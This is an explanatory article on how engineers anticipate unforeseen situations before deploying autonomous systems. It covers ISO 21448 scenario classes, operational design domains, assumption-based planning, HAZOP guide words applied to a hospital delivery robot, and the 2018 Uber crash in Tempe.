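# Anticipating unknown events before an AI system is deployed

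## Why unknown events can be prepared for without listing them

Anticipating unknown events is the part of safety engineering that deals with situations nobody has described before a system goes into use, whether the system is a self-driving car, a hospital robot or a software agent. Developers write down the conditions they designed the system for, analyse how it could do harm, vary the conditions in tests and simulations, estimate how much they have still not found, and keep learning once the system is in service. They can do all this without a complete list of future events. An analyst can instead list the ways the task or its surroundings may differ from what the designers assumed, and work out what the system would do in each case.

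A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It shares corridors and lifts with beds and visitors, and can call a remote operator. Its designers assume, among other things, that the corridor ahead will stay passable. They can't list everything that might block it, which could be a burst pipe, a film crew, or a row of beds that porters left there during an evacuation. But all of these events break the same assumption, so the designers can ask what the robot does when that assumption fails. They can ask whether it stops, whether it leaves room for a bed to pass, and how long the ward can wait for the medicine. They can answer these questions without predicting which event will occur.

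The method is only as good as the list of assumptions, and some assumptions are never written down. Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* that undocumented, built-in assumptions can escape both expert reviews and risk analyses.

### Hazards and what sets them off

Much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicle safety. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers harm that a vehicle can do even when nothing in it has broken. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO began studying a working draft of a second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026, but the 2022 edition is still the published one.

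A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. For example, a robot standing still across a ward door may bother nobody at three in the morning, but if a patient inside has a cardiac arrest, it keeps the resuscitation team out. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) depicts a hazard as a region in the space of the system's possible states from which harm is likely. Defining a hazard as a state of the system rather than of its surroundings is useful because a team can hope to list the dangerous states of its own machine, but not all the surroundings that make them dangerous.

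When no part has failed, hazardous behaviour results from a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the system's specification or performance. In ISO's example of a specification gap, the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, so the car cannot process it properly. A sensor's limited range is a performance gap. An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in a scenario that brings about that behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of situations over time, including the actors, surroundings and events. In ISO's illustration, a car on a highway brakes because its emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

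*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of the software that plans a car's path, makes the more general point that insufficiencies lead to hazards only in specific scenarios. An insufficiency can therefore go unnoticed through thousands of deliveries because the robot has not yet met the condition that exposes it.

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions for which the developers designed the system, such as places, weather, speeds and kinds of people present. The robot's might include level indoor floors, working lights and a top speed of 1 metre per second. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO 21448 extends the search for hazards beyond this domain. One reason is that people use systems outside their stated conditions.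 If a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car then fails to react to a stop sign, ISO counts the driver's action as misuse that can act as a triggering condition. A nurse who sends the robot across the car park to another building misuses it in a similar way. There are also gaps within the domain. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), a study of scenario generation for autonomous systems, observes that a written domain may not capture every possible scenario.

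### The four scenario classes

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, numbered 1 to 4, by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know of them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1. A visitor walks towards the robot, which slows down and passes. | Area 2. Porters push a bed out of a lift faster than the robot can back away. |
| Unknown | Area 4. A clown visits the children's ward, and the robot treats the clown like any other visitor. | Area 3. The developers can give no example: once they can describe one, it belongs in area 2. |

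Discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. A change to the design, or a restriction on use, can then move it to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, but for unknown scenarios they must show by statistical testing that the residual risk (the risk left after they have dealt with the identified hazards) is low enough.

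The size of an area in the table represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. A team that removes fifty very rare situations from area 3 may help patients less than one that finds a single awkward lift door on a busy route.

A scenario can be known to one organisation and unknown to another. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023), a review of 159 articles on generating driving scenarios, found no objective definition of "known", and a manufacturer and a testing body may each keep their own database. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system as well as the scenario. For example, the porters may know that the east lift closes early on anything slow when the robot's manufacturer does not. For the manufacturer,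 that scenario is in area 3 (unknown and hazardous), and one conversation with the porters would move it to area 2 (known and hazardous).

Tests of AI models also concentrate on what researchers already know. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses slightly different categories, sorting benchmarks, or standard test sets, by how well researchers understand a risk. Most benchmarks evaluate predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The paper counts 33 that deal with behaviours researchers anticipate but do not yet fully understand, and two that deal with entirely unforeseen behaviours.

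### Why full enumeration fails

Even a large team probably could not empty area 3 through effort alone. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why an engineer cannot predict everything that a self-driving car or "an in-hospital delivery-assistant robot" will encounter.

New inventions are the most obvious source of unknown events. People will keep inventing things after the system is deployed, and its owners may not install updates that account for them. Dietterich's example for cars is the Onewheel, a powered board with a single wheel. If the hospital robot is successful, its manufacturer will also sell it in countries its developers never studied, where people have different habits about who walks where. Finally, developers choose not to design for some events they have thought of, to save time and money, because they trust people nearby to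 cope. These events become dangerous if the hospital later cuts its night staff and nobody remembers that the design relied on them.

Factors can combine in too many ways to list. If 20 factors describe a delivery and each can take only three values, there are 3 to the power of 20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A simulator that ran one every second would need 110 years to run them all. Real factors take far more than three values, and their order in time also matters. Hodge and colleagues give a small example from robot navigation, where an obstacle in a certain place may cause a hazard only if other obstacles stand in certain other places.

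Attackers look for what the developers did not prepare for, so they can use any published list of precautions to decide which attacks not to try. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to a separate standard, so a team that follows only ISO 21448 has not covered unexpected attacks.

Dietterich describes another drawback of working from a list. Engineers usually list the known hazards, add a safety margin for each, and then optimise for cost or weight. The optimum tends to lie near the edge of what the margins permit. The resulting system is robust against the listed hazards but fragile against others, because a small change in conditions can push it into a failure nobody considered.

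*Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2022), a French transport ministry paper, quotes the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, which requires scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every possible situation, but how much counts as foreseeable depends on how well they have searched.

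### Three kinds of unknown

Whether a search can find an unknown scenario depends on how that scenario differs from the ones already listed. In the simplest case, a known factor takes an untried value. For example, the team tested the robot in bright and dim corridors, but a power cut leaves it in near darkness. In another case, familiar values occur in an untried combination. The robot has handled a wet floor, a full load and a bed coming out of the lift separately, but never all at once. In the hardest case, the analyst has left out a factor. The analyst did not list magnetic fields, for example, and the hospital then installs a scanner behind the corridor wall.

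Research on driving uses similar categories, but their names are less consistent. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, distinguishes boundary cases, corner cases and novelties. In a boundary case, one parameter reaches an extreme. In a corner case, several normal conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. A novelty is a new addition to the environment. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that many writers use "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms, so the plain descriptions (untried value, untried combination, missing factor) are safer.

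Dietterich distinguishes what a system can represent, what its designers know, and what is possible. A factor missing from the system's model may therefore be known or unknown to its designers. For example, a robot's model may omit a guide dog asleep in the corridor even though every designer has seen a guide dog, and a good question would help them think of it. Questions can't help them think of a device that nobody has invented. To prepare for such a device, the team can only work from the assumption it would violate, such as that anything in the corridor is visible to the robot's sensors.

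*Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) shows formally how an existing description can guide a search for unknowns. It lists known objects as the rows of a table and their known attributes as the columns, with a cross wherever an object has an attribute. Any later discovery that a known object has another known attribute must fall in a blank cell, so those are the cells to search. For the robot, the cell for "visitor" and "moves faster than 1 metre per second" may be blank until someone thinks of a child on a scooter.

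Examining the blanks in a table can reveal only links between objects and attributes already listed. In Sinclair-Desgagné's example, the first table has three objects and three attributes, with four blanks. Two more objects and one more attribute are then discovered, along with six new links. Only one of these links connects an original object to an original attribute; the other five involve an object or attribute missing from the first table. The hope is that finding the one discoverable link will lead an investigator to the rest, but Sinclair-Desgagné acknowledges that the scheme has yet to prove fruitful in practice.

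Every method in use reaches some of these unknowns and misses others. A program that sweeps a factor through its range finds untried values, and one that crosses lists of factors finds untried combinations. According to the French ministry paper, the main purpose of generating scenarios from combined descriptors is to shrink the unknown space in this way, leaving the seriousness of each scenario for later analysis. Neither program can add a factor that its inputs lack. Birkemeyer and colleagues checked for missing factors in the driving-scenario techniques that address every layer of a scenario, from road surface to weather. No automated technique covered all the elements a real road would probably need; gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a defective traffic-light bulb were among those missing. The reviewers spotted the omissions from their own knowledge of roads. People can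 supply missing factors, but only from what they know, and they cannot write millions of scenarios.

### Anticipation, forecasting and detection

Forecasting estimates whether or when a particular event will happen. A hospital might use maintenance records to forecast how many days a year its lifts will be out of service, to help decide how many spare routes to provide. Anticipation means working out what follows if a lift is unavailable, whatever the cause. In *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) compare forecasting to home insurance, where the risks are familiar and decades of claims show how likely they are. They argue that where new risks keep appearing, an agent should guard against the worst outcomes even if it cannot predict any single one.

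Marron and colleagues suggest practising this before deployment by imagining the system in a related but harsher setting, then identifying which problems could also arise in the real one. Their example is a hospital delivery vehicle imagined on a factory floor, where there is oil on the ground and workers wear ear protection. The hospital equivalents are spilt gel and patients who cannot hear the vehicle's warning tone. Their position paper offers design principles and examples, but does not test whether teams that follow the principles find more problems.

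Detection happens later, during operation, when the system flags an input unlike any it has processed before. This is difficult. Dietterich's group trained a program to identify 54 kinds of stream invertebrate from photographs, with about 90% accuracy, but American fresh water contains about 1,200 insect species. In 2011 the group estimated that the program would accept a fifth of unfamiliar specimens and reject a fifth of familiar ones if its detection threshold were set to make the two error rates equal. Dietterich judged the program unusable until someone solved this problem.

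Deep neural networks have not fully solved this problem either. One of the better methods treats an image as unfamiliar when the network's highest score for any known class is low. On other image collections, it reached between 0.73 and 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dietterich calls this promising but incomplete. The method detects the absence of familiar features, so it tends to miss unfamiliar features added to a familiar object, such as wings on an elephant. Dietterich expects models trained on very broad data to represent the world much more fully, though he warns that what they have learned may be unreliable.

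The developers would have to make some decisions in advance even if the robot had a perfect detector. If it detects something strange and stops, they must already have considered whether it may stop in a lift doorway and whether the remote operator can see enough to help. An untried combination may also contain nothing strange to detect. Amos-Binks and colleagues give the example of a truck loaded with traffic lights. A car's vision system can identify the truck and the lights correctly, and the car may still brake on a freeway for lights that don't control a junction.

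## Describing the task, the environment and the assumptions

Every later analysis starts from a written description of what the system does, where and among whom it works, and what its designers assume. For the hospital robot, the description can begin with a list of functions: collecting a sealed box at the pharmacy, finding its way to a ward, riding lifts, letting people and beds pass, handing the box to a nurse, and calling the remote operator when it can't continue. Separate functions are easier to question than a general purpose. A team that writes only "delivers medicines" may not think to ask what happens when the lift stops between floors.

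### Stating the operational design domain

For self-driving vehicles, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a taxonomy for describing the operational design domain. The taxonomy has three main branches. Scenery covers things that don't move, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Developers work down each branch and state what they include, what they exclude, and what they allow only under certain conditions.

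The boundaries have to be objective. Someone deciding whether the robot may enter a dim corridor can't use "good lighting" as a limit, but a sensor can check for "at least 50 lux at floor level". The robot's domain might also exclude ramps steeper than 3 degrees and allow lift travel only while the hospital's wireless network is working.

ISO distinguishes the design domain, which specifies the conditions the system is built for, from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions where it will work. Comparing the two is an easy way to find problems early. If the hospital's own list includes a steep ramp to the old wing, the team learns about the ramp before the robot has to use it. ISO accepts that in practice no design domain will cover everything in the target domain, so the system also needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its design domain.

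ISO includes the behaviour of other road users in scenarios, not in the domain. A team can therefore follow the taxonomy correctly and list pedestrians as present without recording where it expects them to cross.

### Dividing the surroundings into layers

A second tool helps a team check for gaps in its description. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) takes a model that the German research project PEGASUS had used for motorways and extends it to cities. The model covers only road traffic, so its layers need new contents for a hospital and more drastic changes for software. The right-hand column below is for an imagined software agent that reorders stock for the hospital pharmacy.

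| Layer on the road | Hospital robot | Stock-ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Roads, markings, signs, traffic lights | Corridors, doors, lifts, floor markings | Databases and tools it may use, and its permissions |
| 2. Roadside structures | Handrails, desks, wall-mounted equipment | Connected systems it doesn't control, such as accounts |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Building work, a closed corridor | Maintenance, a half-finished data migration |
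| 4. Moving or movable objects | Beds, patients, visitors, trolleys | Staff, other agents and scheduled jobs editing the same records |
| 5. Weather and light | Lighting, wet floors, smoke, noise | Heavy load, slow responses, month-end deadlines |
| 6. Digital information | Lift status, alarms, wireless coverage | Stock counts, prices and messages it reads |

Scholtes and colleagues sort things partly by whether they change during a scenario. The first three layers stay fixed, while layers 4 and above include changes over time. A tree is in layer 2 while it stands beside the road, layer 4 while it falls, and layer 3 once it lies across the lane. A parked car and a bed that porters have left in a corridor are both in layer 4 because they could move. The truck loaded with traffic lights that Amos-Binks and colleagues describe is confusing because traffic lights are layer 1 objects, but the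 truck moves them around in layer 4.

"Temporary" has no fixed time limit here because German rules on roadworks, road markings and buildings use different limits. For the robot, a practical limit is the interval between map updates. If technicians update the map monthly, a partition that stands for two weeks is a temporary change that the robot will meet without warning.

One object can also belong to several layers. A traffic light's position is in layer 1 and its current colour is in layer 6. Scholtes and colleagues want digital messages recorded separately from the facts they describe, especially when the two differ. In the robot's case, the lift may be stuck on the second floor while its controller reports that it is on the third. The distinction matters more for the stock-ordering agent, because nearly all its information about the shelves comes from records. A recorded count of 40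 may refer to boxes or tablets, and may be a week old.

Developers can make the layers more exact by using them as the top level of an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things, their properties and their relations, as *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) does. Scholtes and colleagues deliberately limited their model to what an observer could physically see, so it omits goals, norms and expected behaviour, and adding detail doesn't supply them. Designers have to write down what they expect of the surroundings in a separate step.

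### Finding the hidden assumptions

A method for this step comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder et al., 1993) describes work that the research institute RAND did for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when past trends had become a poor guide to the future. Planners using the method start with an existing plan and identify what it depends on.

They define an assumption as a claim about the future that current operations or plans depend on. An assumption is important if its being false would significantly change those plans, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. The period needs an end date because any assumption could fail given unlimited time. For the robot, the period might be the five years of a service contract.

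An engineering team can turn the first three steps of the method into questions about each function:

- What must be true for this function to work?
- How could that stop being true?
- What sign would show that it was changing?

Two further steps use the answers to plan actions. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if that would help), while a hedging action prepares for its failure. If the robot needs a working lift, the hospital could schedule lift repairs outside delivery hours (shaping) and keep urgent medicines on the ward (hedging).

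Assumptions are hard to list because people don't notice what they take for granted. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book on the method, attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. To find assumptions, Dewar and colleagues advise looking at statements that reflect a real choice. For example, "The robot waits in the lift lobby" makes sense only if the lobby has room for both the robot and a bed. "The robot moves safely" reveals little, since nobody would choose the opposite. Another sign of an assumption is that the plan relies on something but has no instructions for doing without it.

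Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan. The planners had stated 15 of them and left eight implicit. Among the nine printed as examples, Dewar and colleagues considered only the implicit ones arguably important. This is one case, judged by the people who developed the method, but it suggests that a team should also look for assumptions that its documents don't state.

For the second question, outsiders may do better than the plan's own writers. RAND asked a group of analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before working out the Army's new job. The questions showed what the participants thought might have changed. A hospital could ask a porter to imagine returning after five years away. Before letting the robot out of the pharmacy, the porter could ask ten questions, such as "Are there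 still two nurses on at night?"

*Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a thesis written with Volkswagen, groups the environmental conditions that make driving difficult into the presence or absence of a factor, its behaviour, and interactions between factors. These groups offer a more systematic way to find how an assumption could fail. For example, the assumption that beds can get past the robot could fail because a parked trolley takes up the space, a porter pulls a bed backwards without looking, or a bed and a cleaning machine reach the robot together.

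It is worth recording several ways each assumption could fail, including unlikely ones. The Army had long assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed, such as a European request to leave or a change in American public opinion. The one that happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, would not have seemed the most plausible.

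The sign, which Dewar and colleagues call a signpost, has to be specific enough for someone to watch. They retell an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on the assumption that gas prices would hold, but a political thaw could have let cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Shell's planners therefore named reformers whose rise would signal a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist he brought to Moscow as his chief adviser in 1985.

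Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. Their evidence is that Army planners found the method useful, which does not show that it prevents accidents.

### The robot's assumptions

Applied to the robot, the three questions might produce a list like this:

| Function | What must be true | How it could stop being true | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
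| Find the way | The building matches the stored map | Builders move a fire door overnight | Repeated position corrections at one spot |
| Avoid obstacles | The sensors can detect anything in the corridor | The hospital installs a clear glass screen | The bumper touches something absent from the sensor log |
| Ride lifts | The controller reports the correct floor | A technician resets it and the numbering shifts | The reported floor disagrees with a marker by the door |
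| Let beds pass | Beds approach slowly enough for the robot to clear the way | A team runs with a patient in cardiac arrest | Staff push the robot aside |
| Hand over medicines | A nurse is free to take the box | The ward cuts its night staff | Waits grow longer after 10 p.m. |
| Call for help | The operator answers within a minute | A network fault stops ten robots at once | Calls begin to queue |
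| Stop when unsure | A stationary robot harms nobody | It stops across the door of a room where a patient needs resuscitation | Stops cluster near ward doors |

A team working through the layers would probably have found the first three rows. The last four depend on what people do and need, so they are easier to miss. The team should also look for assumptions that can fail together. If lift control and calls to the operator use the same wireless network, one outage cuts off both the lift and the operator who could help.

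### A missing assumption in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber restricted testing in the area to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and roads other than highways, and ruled out heavy rain and snow. It set no restriction on lighting. The car was within all of these limits when it approached her.

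But the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before braking because of concerns about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

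The missing allowance doesn't explain the crash by itself. If the software had kept classifying the woman as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, along with the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and the state's weak oversight.

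Uber later changed the software to allow for crossings anywhere and to remember an object's earlier positions. In the company's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation can't show how much allowing for crossings anywhere contributed.

Uber could have found this assumption from what it already knew. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company even used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, but its software design left them out. Reviewers who asked "what must be true about where people cross?" could have noticed this mismatch.

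Uber also assumed that the operator would be watching. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber came to depend more heavily on this assumption as it disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and, in autumn 2017, reduced the crew from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, a sign that operators were not always watching. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

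### Choosing a narrow or a broad domain

A narrower domain leaves less to analyse. If the hospital fixes eight of the robot's 20 three-valued factors, for example by using one floor and one type of load, the time the simulator takes to run every combination would fall from 110 years to about six days. Uber narrowed its domain when it resumed testing in December 2018, keeping to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Lower speed also gives the system more time to check what it has detected. Uber told the NTSB that it had removed the one-second braking delay without causing more false alarms at the new speed.

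The drawback of a narrow domain is that a system can easily leave it, perhaps without detecting that it has. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that safety engineers have often relied on a human, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather, to respect the limits. A system without a driver has to reject trips outside its domain, and respond acceptably when an unexpected event forces it out at short notice. Uber's software enforced the map limit by not engaging elsewhere, but relied on operators to follow the weather limits.

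Stopping at the boundary may not be safe. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco, a count that later rose to 74. None of the incidents definitively led to injury, but they delayed and distracted responders. In another incident, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded robotaxis on a street that the event didn't involve.

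A system leaves a broad domain less often than a narrow one, but the developers then have to show that it can handle everything in that domain. If they define the domain as "all corridors, at all hours", supporting that claim may take years of analysis and testing.

A narrow domain with limits the robot can measure, such as slope, light and location, is probably the better starting point. The team should still describe the whole hospital, because the robot may still encounter conditions that the domain excludes. ISO also calls for tests outside the design domain, which would show whether the robot detects that it has crossed a limit and what it does next. The robot can't enforce a limit such as "no evacuation under way" using its own sensors. The hospital would have to connect it to the fire alarm, or the designers would have to make it safe among people leaving in a hurry.

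## Asking a team how the task could deviate

A list of assumptions contains only those somebody noticed. To find more, developers can bring together people with different jobs to question each function of the system in a fixed order.

### HAZOP step by step

The best-known procedure of this kind is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers first developed for chemical plants. It uses guide words, which are prompts such as "no", "more" and "late". The team applies each word to what the system should do, to suggest ways in which it might do something else. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of methods for nuclear instrumentation and control, describes the whole study, from setting the system's boundaries to deciding what to change. The core of it is a loop:

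1. Choose a part of the system, such as one function of the robot. It should be small enough that the team won't miss deviations, but large enough to keep the workload manageable.
2. State its intention, meaning what it should do and under what conditions.
3. Apply a guide word and write the resulting deviation as a sentence.
4. Ask what the deviation could lead to. If it could lead to harm, list the possible causes.
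5. Record the safeguards that already exist and decide whether they are adequate. If they aren't, recommend a change or ask someone to investigate.
6. Go on to the next guide word, and then to the next part.

In a chemical plant, the team pairs guide words with physical quantities, so "more" and "pressure" give "high pressure". For a robot, the team can apply the guide words to the wording of the intention.

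### Entering the lift

One function of the hospital robot is to enter the lift when the door is open. Its full intention might read: "When the lift has stopped at the robot's floor and the door is fully open, the robot drives in, turns to face the door and stops clear of it." *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) lists the 11 guide words of the international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882. The table applies them to this intention, using invented deviations and causes.

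| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot stays in the lobby | A half-deflated get-well balloon is hovering in the lift, and the robot treats it as an obstacle |
| More | It drives in too far | A mirror on the back wall makes the lift look twice as deep |
| Less | It stops halfway through the door | The lift has sunk slightly under the weight of a bed, and the step stops the wheels |
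| As well as | It enters, and so does somebody who shouldn't | A patient with dementia follows it off the ward |
| Part of | It drives in but doesn't turn round | Passengers crowd round to read a birthday card that nurses have taped to it |
| Reverse | It drives out instead of in | A passenger reopens the door, and the robot takes this for its destination |
| Other than | It enters something that isn't the lift | Engineers have propped the lobby door open while the lift is on another floor |
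| Early | It starts before the door is fully open | The neighbouring lift arrives, and the robot responds to its chime |
| Late | It starts as the door is closing | Visitors wait for the robot to go first while it waits for them |
| Before | It goes in ahead of an urgent bed | Porters hold the bed back to let people out, and the robot takes the space |
| After | It goes in after the lift controller has recorded it as aboard | A network delay delivers the "aboard" message from its previous trip |

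"Early" and "late" refer to clock time, while "before" and "after" refer to the order of events. No part of the robot has broken in any of these cases.

For "other than", the team would record that the robot could fall down the shaft, perhaps onto the engineers. The team might list the controller's report of the lift's position as a safeguard, then learn from a technician that the report can be out of date during repairs. It would then ask a designer whether the robot can detect a missing floor, and ask the hospital to suspend deliveries by that lift while engineers are working on it.

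### Why a few words can produce unfamiliar events

The team uses the guide word "more" to ask what could make the robot drive too far, and this leads them to the mirror. Their question is narrower than "What could go wrong in a lift?" Each guide word specifies one way the task could deviate from the intention, and people then try to remember something that could cause that deviation. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that typical hazard analyses can classify the logical types of hazard, but engineers have to supply the specific events from their own knowledge and intuition.

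A small trial suggests that the discussion matters more than the guide words. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, adapted the words to ask how an assistive robot might depart from what its user expects. Five people with backgrounds in safety, ethics, architecture and narrative analysis tried them in a workshop. Although they ran out of time, they identified hazards that the usual lists omit, such as a user gradually losing confidence in their own abilities. All five considered the discussion that followed the guide words the most useful part. The trial had no comparison group that talked without guide words, so it can't show how much the words contributed.

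The guide words with the widest meaning are the hardest to use. "Other than", for example, covers everything except the intended action, whereas "more" covers only increases. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and observed that teams find it hard to apply such broad words thoroughly. Most of the companies used their own checklists of prompts for each guide word.

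The discussion is also easier if the team applies "other than" to one element of the intention at a time instead of to the whole sentence. Something other than the robot might enter, such as a second robot answering the same call. The robot might do something other than enter, such as wait in the doorway. The door might be something other than open, such as closed but made of glass.

For software, engineers can replace single words with longer phrases. Teikari's examples include "Function uses incorrect inputs" and one about a function that continues after the conditions for stopping it have been met. A team applying the second phrase to the stock-ordering agent might realize that it keeps ordering after the shelf is full, because staff don't enter deliveries until the next morning.

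Teikari also recounts a software HAZOP of a Korean system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. In the module that should respond to low coolant flow, the analysts found that the logic for a preliminary signal cancelled the signal whenever it appeared. They also found that a badly chosen value for one constant could delay the shutdown signal, and that a value of zero would leave the signal permanently on. A search for worn-out parts would have missed these faults because they were in the design.

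### Encounters that have nothing to do with the task

HAZOP starts from the system's functions, so it can miss things that a robot meets by chance. Dogramadzi and colleagues found this at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011, in six sessions analysing a design for a robot waiter. They used a related set of guide words intended for software, including "omission", "early" and "subtle". They identified many internal errors, but the only outside objects that came up were those the job required, such as cups and the bar. Yet the team couldn't judge how serious an error was without knowing what else was in the room, because a robot that crosses a room too fast might knock over a chair or hit a child.

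The group calls these chance encounters "non-mission interactions" and argues that they may be most of what an autonomous robot has to handle. It also warns that a set of guide words can look so complete that manufacturers wrongly trust the result.

Its remedy is environmental survey hazard analysis, which analysts carry out before the usual study of internal failures. They go through the surroundings class by class and list what the robot might meet, including things unrelated to its task. For each item, they write down the normal interaction, how it could fail, what would happen as a result and what would reduce the risk.

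A list of named objects would never end, so the method classifies things by how they might appear to the robot's sensors. Everything is either part of the background or an object. Simple objects resemble points, lines, surfaces or volumes, and a volume may be fixed, movable or already moving. Things that move with a purpose are agents, which include machines, animals and people. For the robot's lift lobby, the survey might begin like this:

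| Class | Something in the lobby | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Background: ground | The gap in front of the lift | A small wheel drops into it |
| Background: conditions | Low winter sun through a window | The glare hides a person from the camera |
| Point | A dropped needle | It sticks in a tyre, and the robot carries it to a ward |
| Line | A visitor's phone-charging cable | The robot drags the phone off a table |
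| Surface | A loose rubber mat | The mat bunches up under the wheels |
| Volume | An empty wheelchair with its brakes off | The robot nudges it towards the stairs |
| Agent: machine | A cleaning robot | Each robot waits for the other to move |
| Agent: animal | A visiting therapy dog | The dog chases the robot |
| Agent: person | A bored child | The child climbs on for a ride |

A student on the Bristol team tried the method on a robot designed to guide residents around a care home. The student's list included full-length mirrors, spilt marbles, exotic pets and children playing with the robot. One worksheet was about a staircase, which the robot might fail to notice or mistake for a wall. The possible results included a fall and a collision with the resident. The proposed measures included a sensor pointing at the floor and a baby gate across the stairs.

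The evidence for the method so far is about whether people can use it. In one trial, four people worked for less than two hours, needed help from the researchers and ignored one column of the form. The care-home list came from brainstorming, without a visit to a care home. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) reports that later participants generally liked the method, but most of them were robotics researchers and students, not safety practitioners. None of these trials compared the hazards found with those found by another method.

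Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that nobody has proved the classes complete, and that the number of combinations may make the method impractical. They add that the method's designers were thinking mainly of vision. A scanner's magnetic field has no visible shape, so an analyst would have to remember it under "conditions" or under the leftover class for other background features. Even a complete set of classes wouldn't guarantee that the analysts thought of every object in each class. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that a newer method, which analyses how control of a system can fail, may also help find chance encounters.

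### The premortem

A premortem needs less preparation. The team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. For the robot, the leader might say that the hospital withdrew it after a year because it had injured a patient. Everyone then writes down reasons before hearing anyone else's, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others.

Little research supports this popular technique. In *The premortem*, Collins traces the usual evidence to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, but in an influential 2007 article, the psychologist Gary Klein described the result as an improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.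 If a team gives 13 reasons instead of 10, the extra three may only restate hazards it had already listed.

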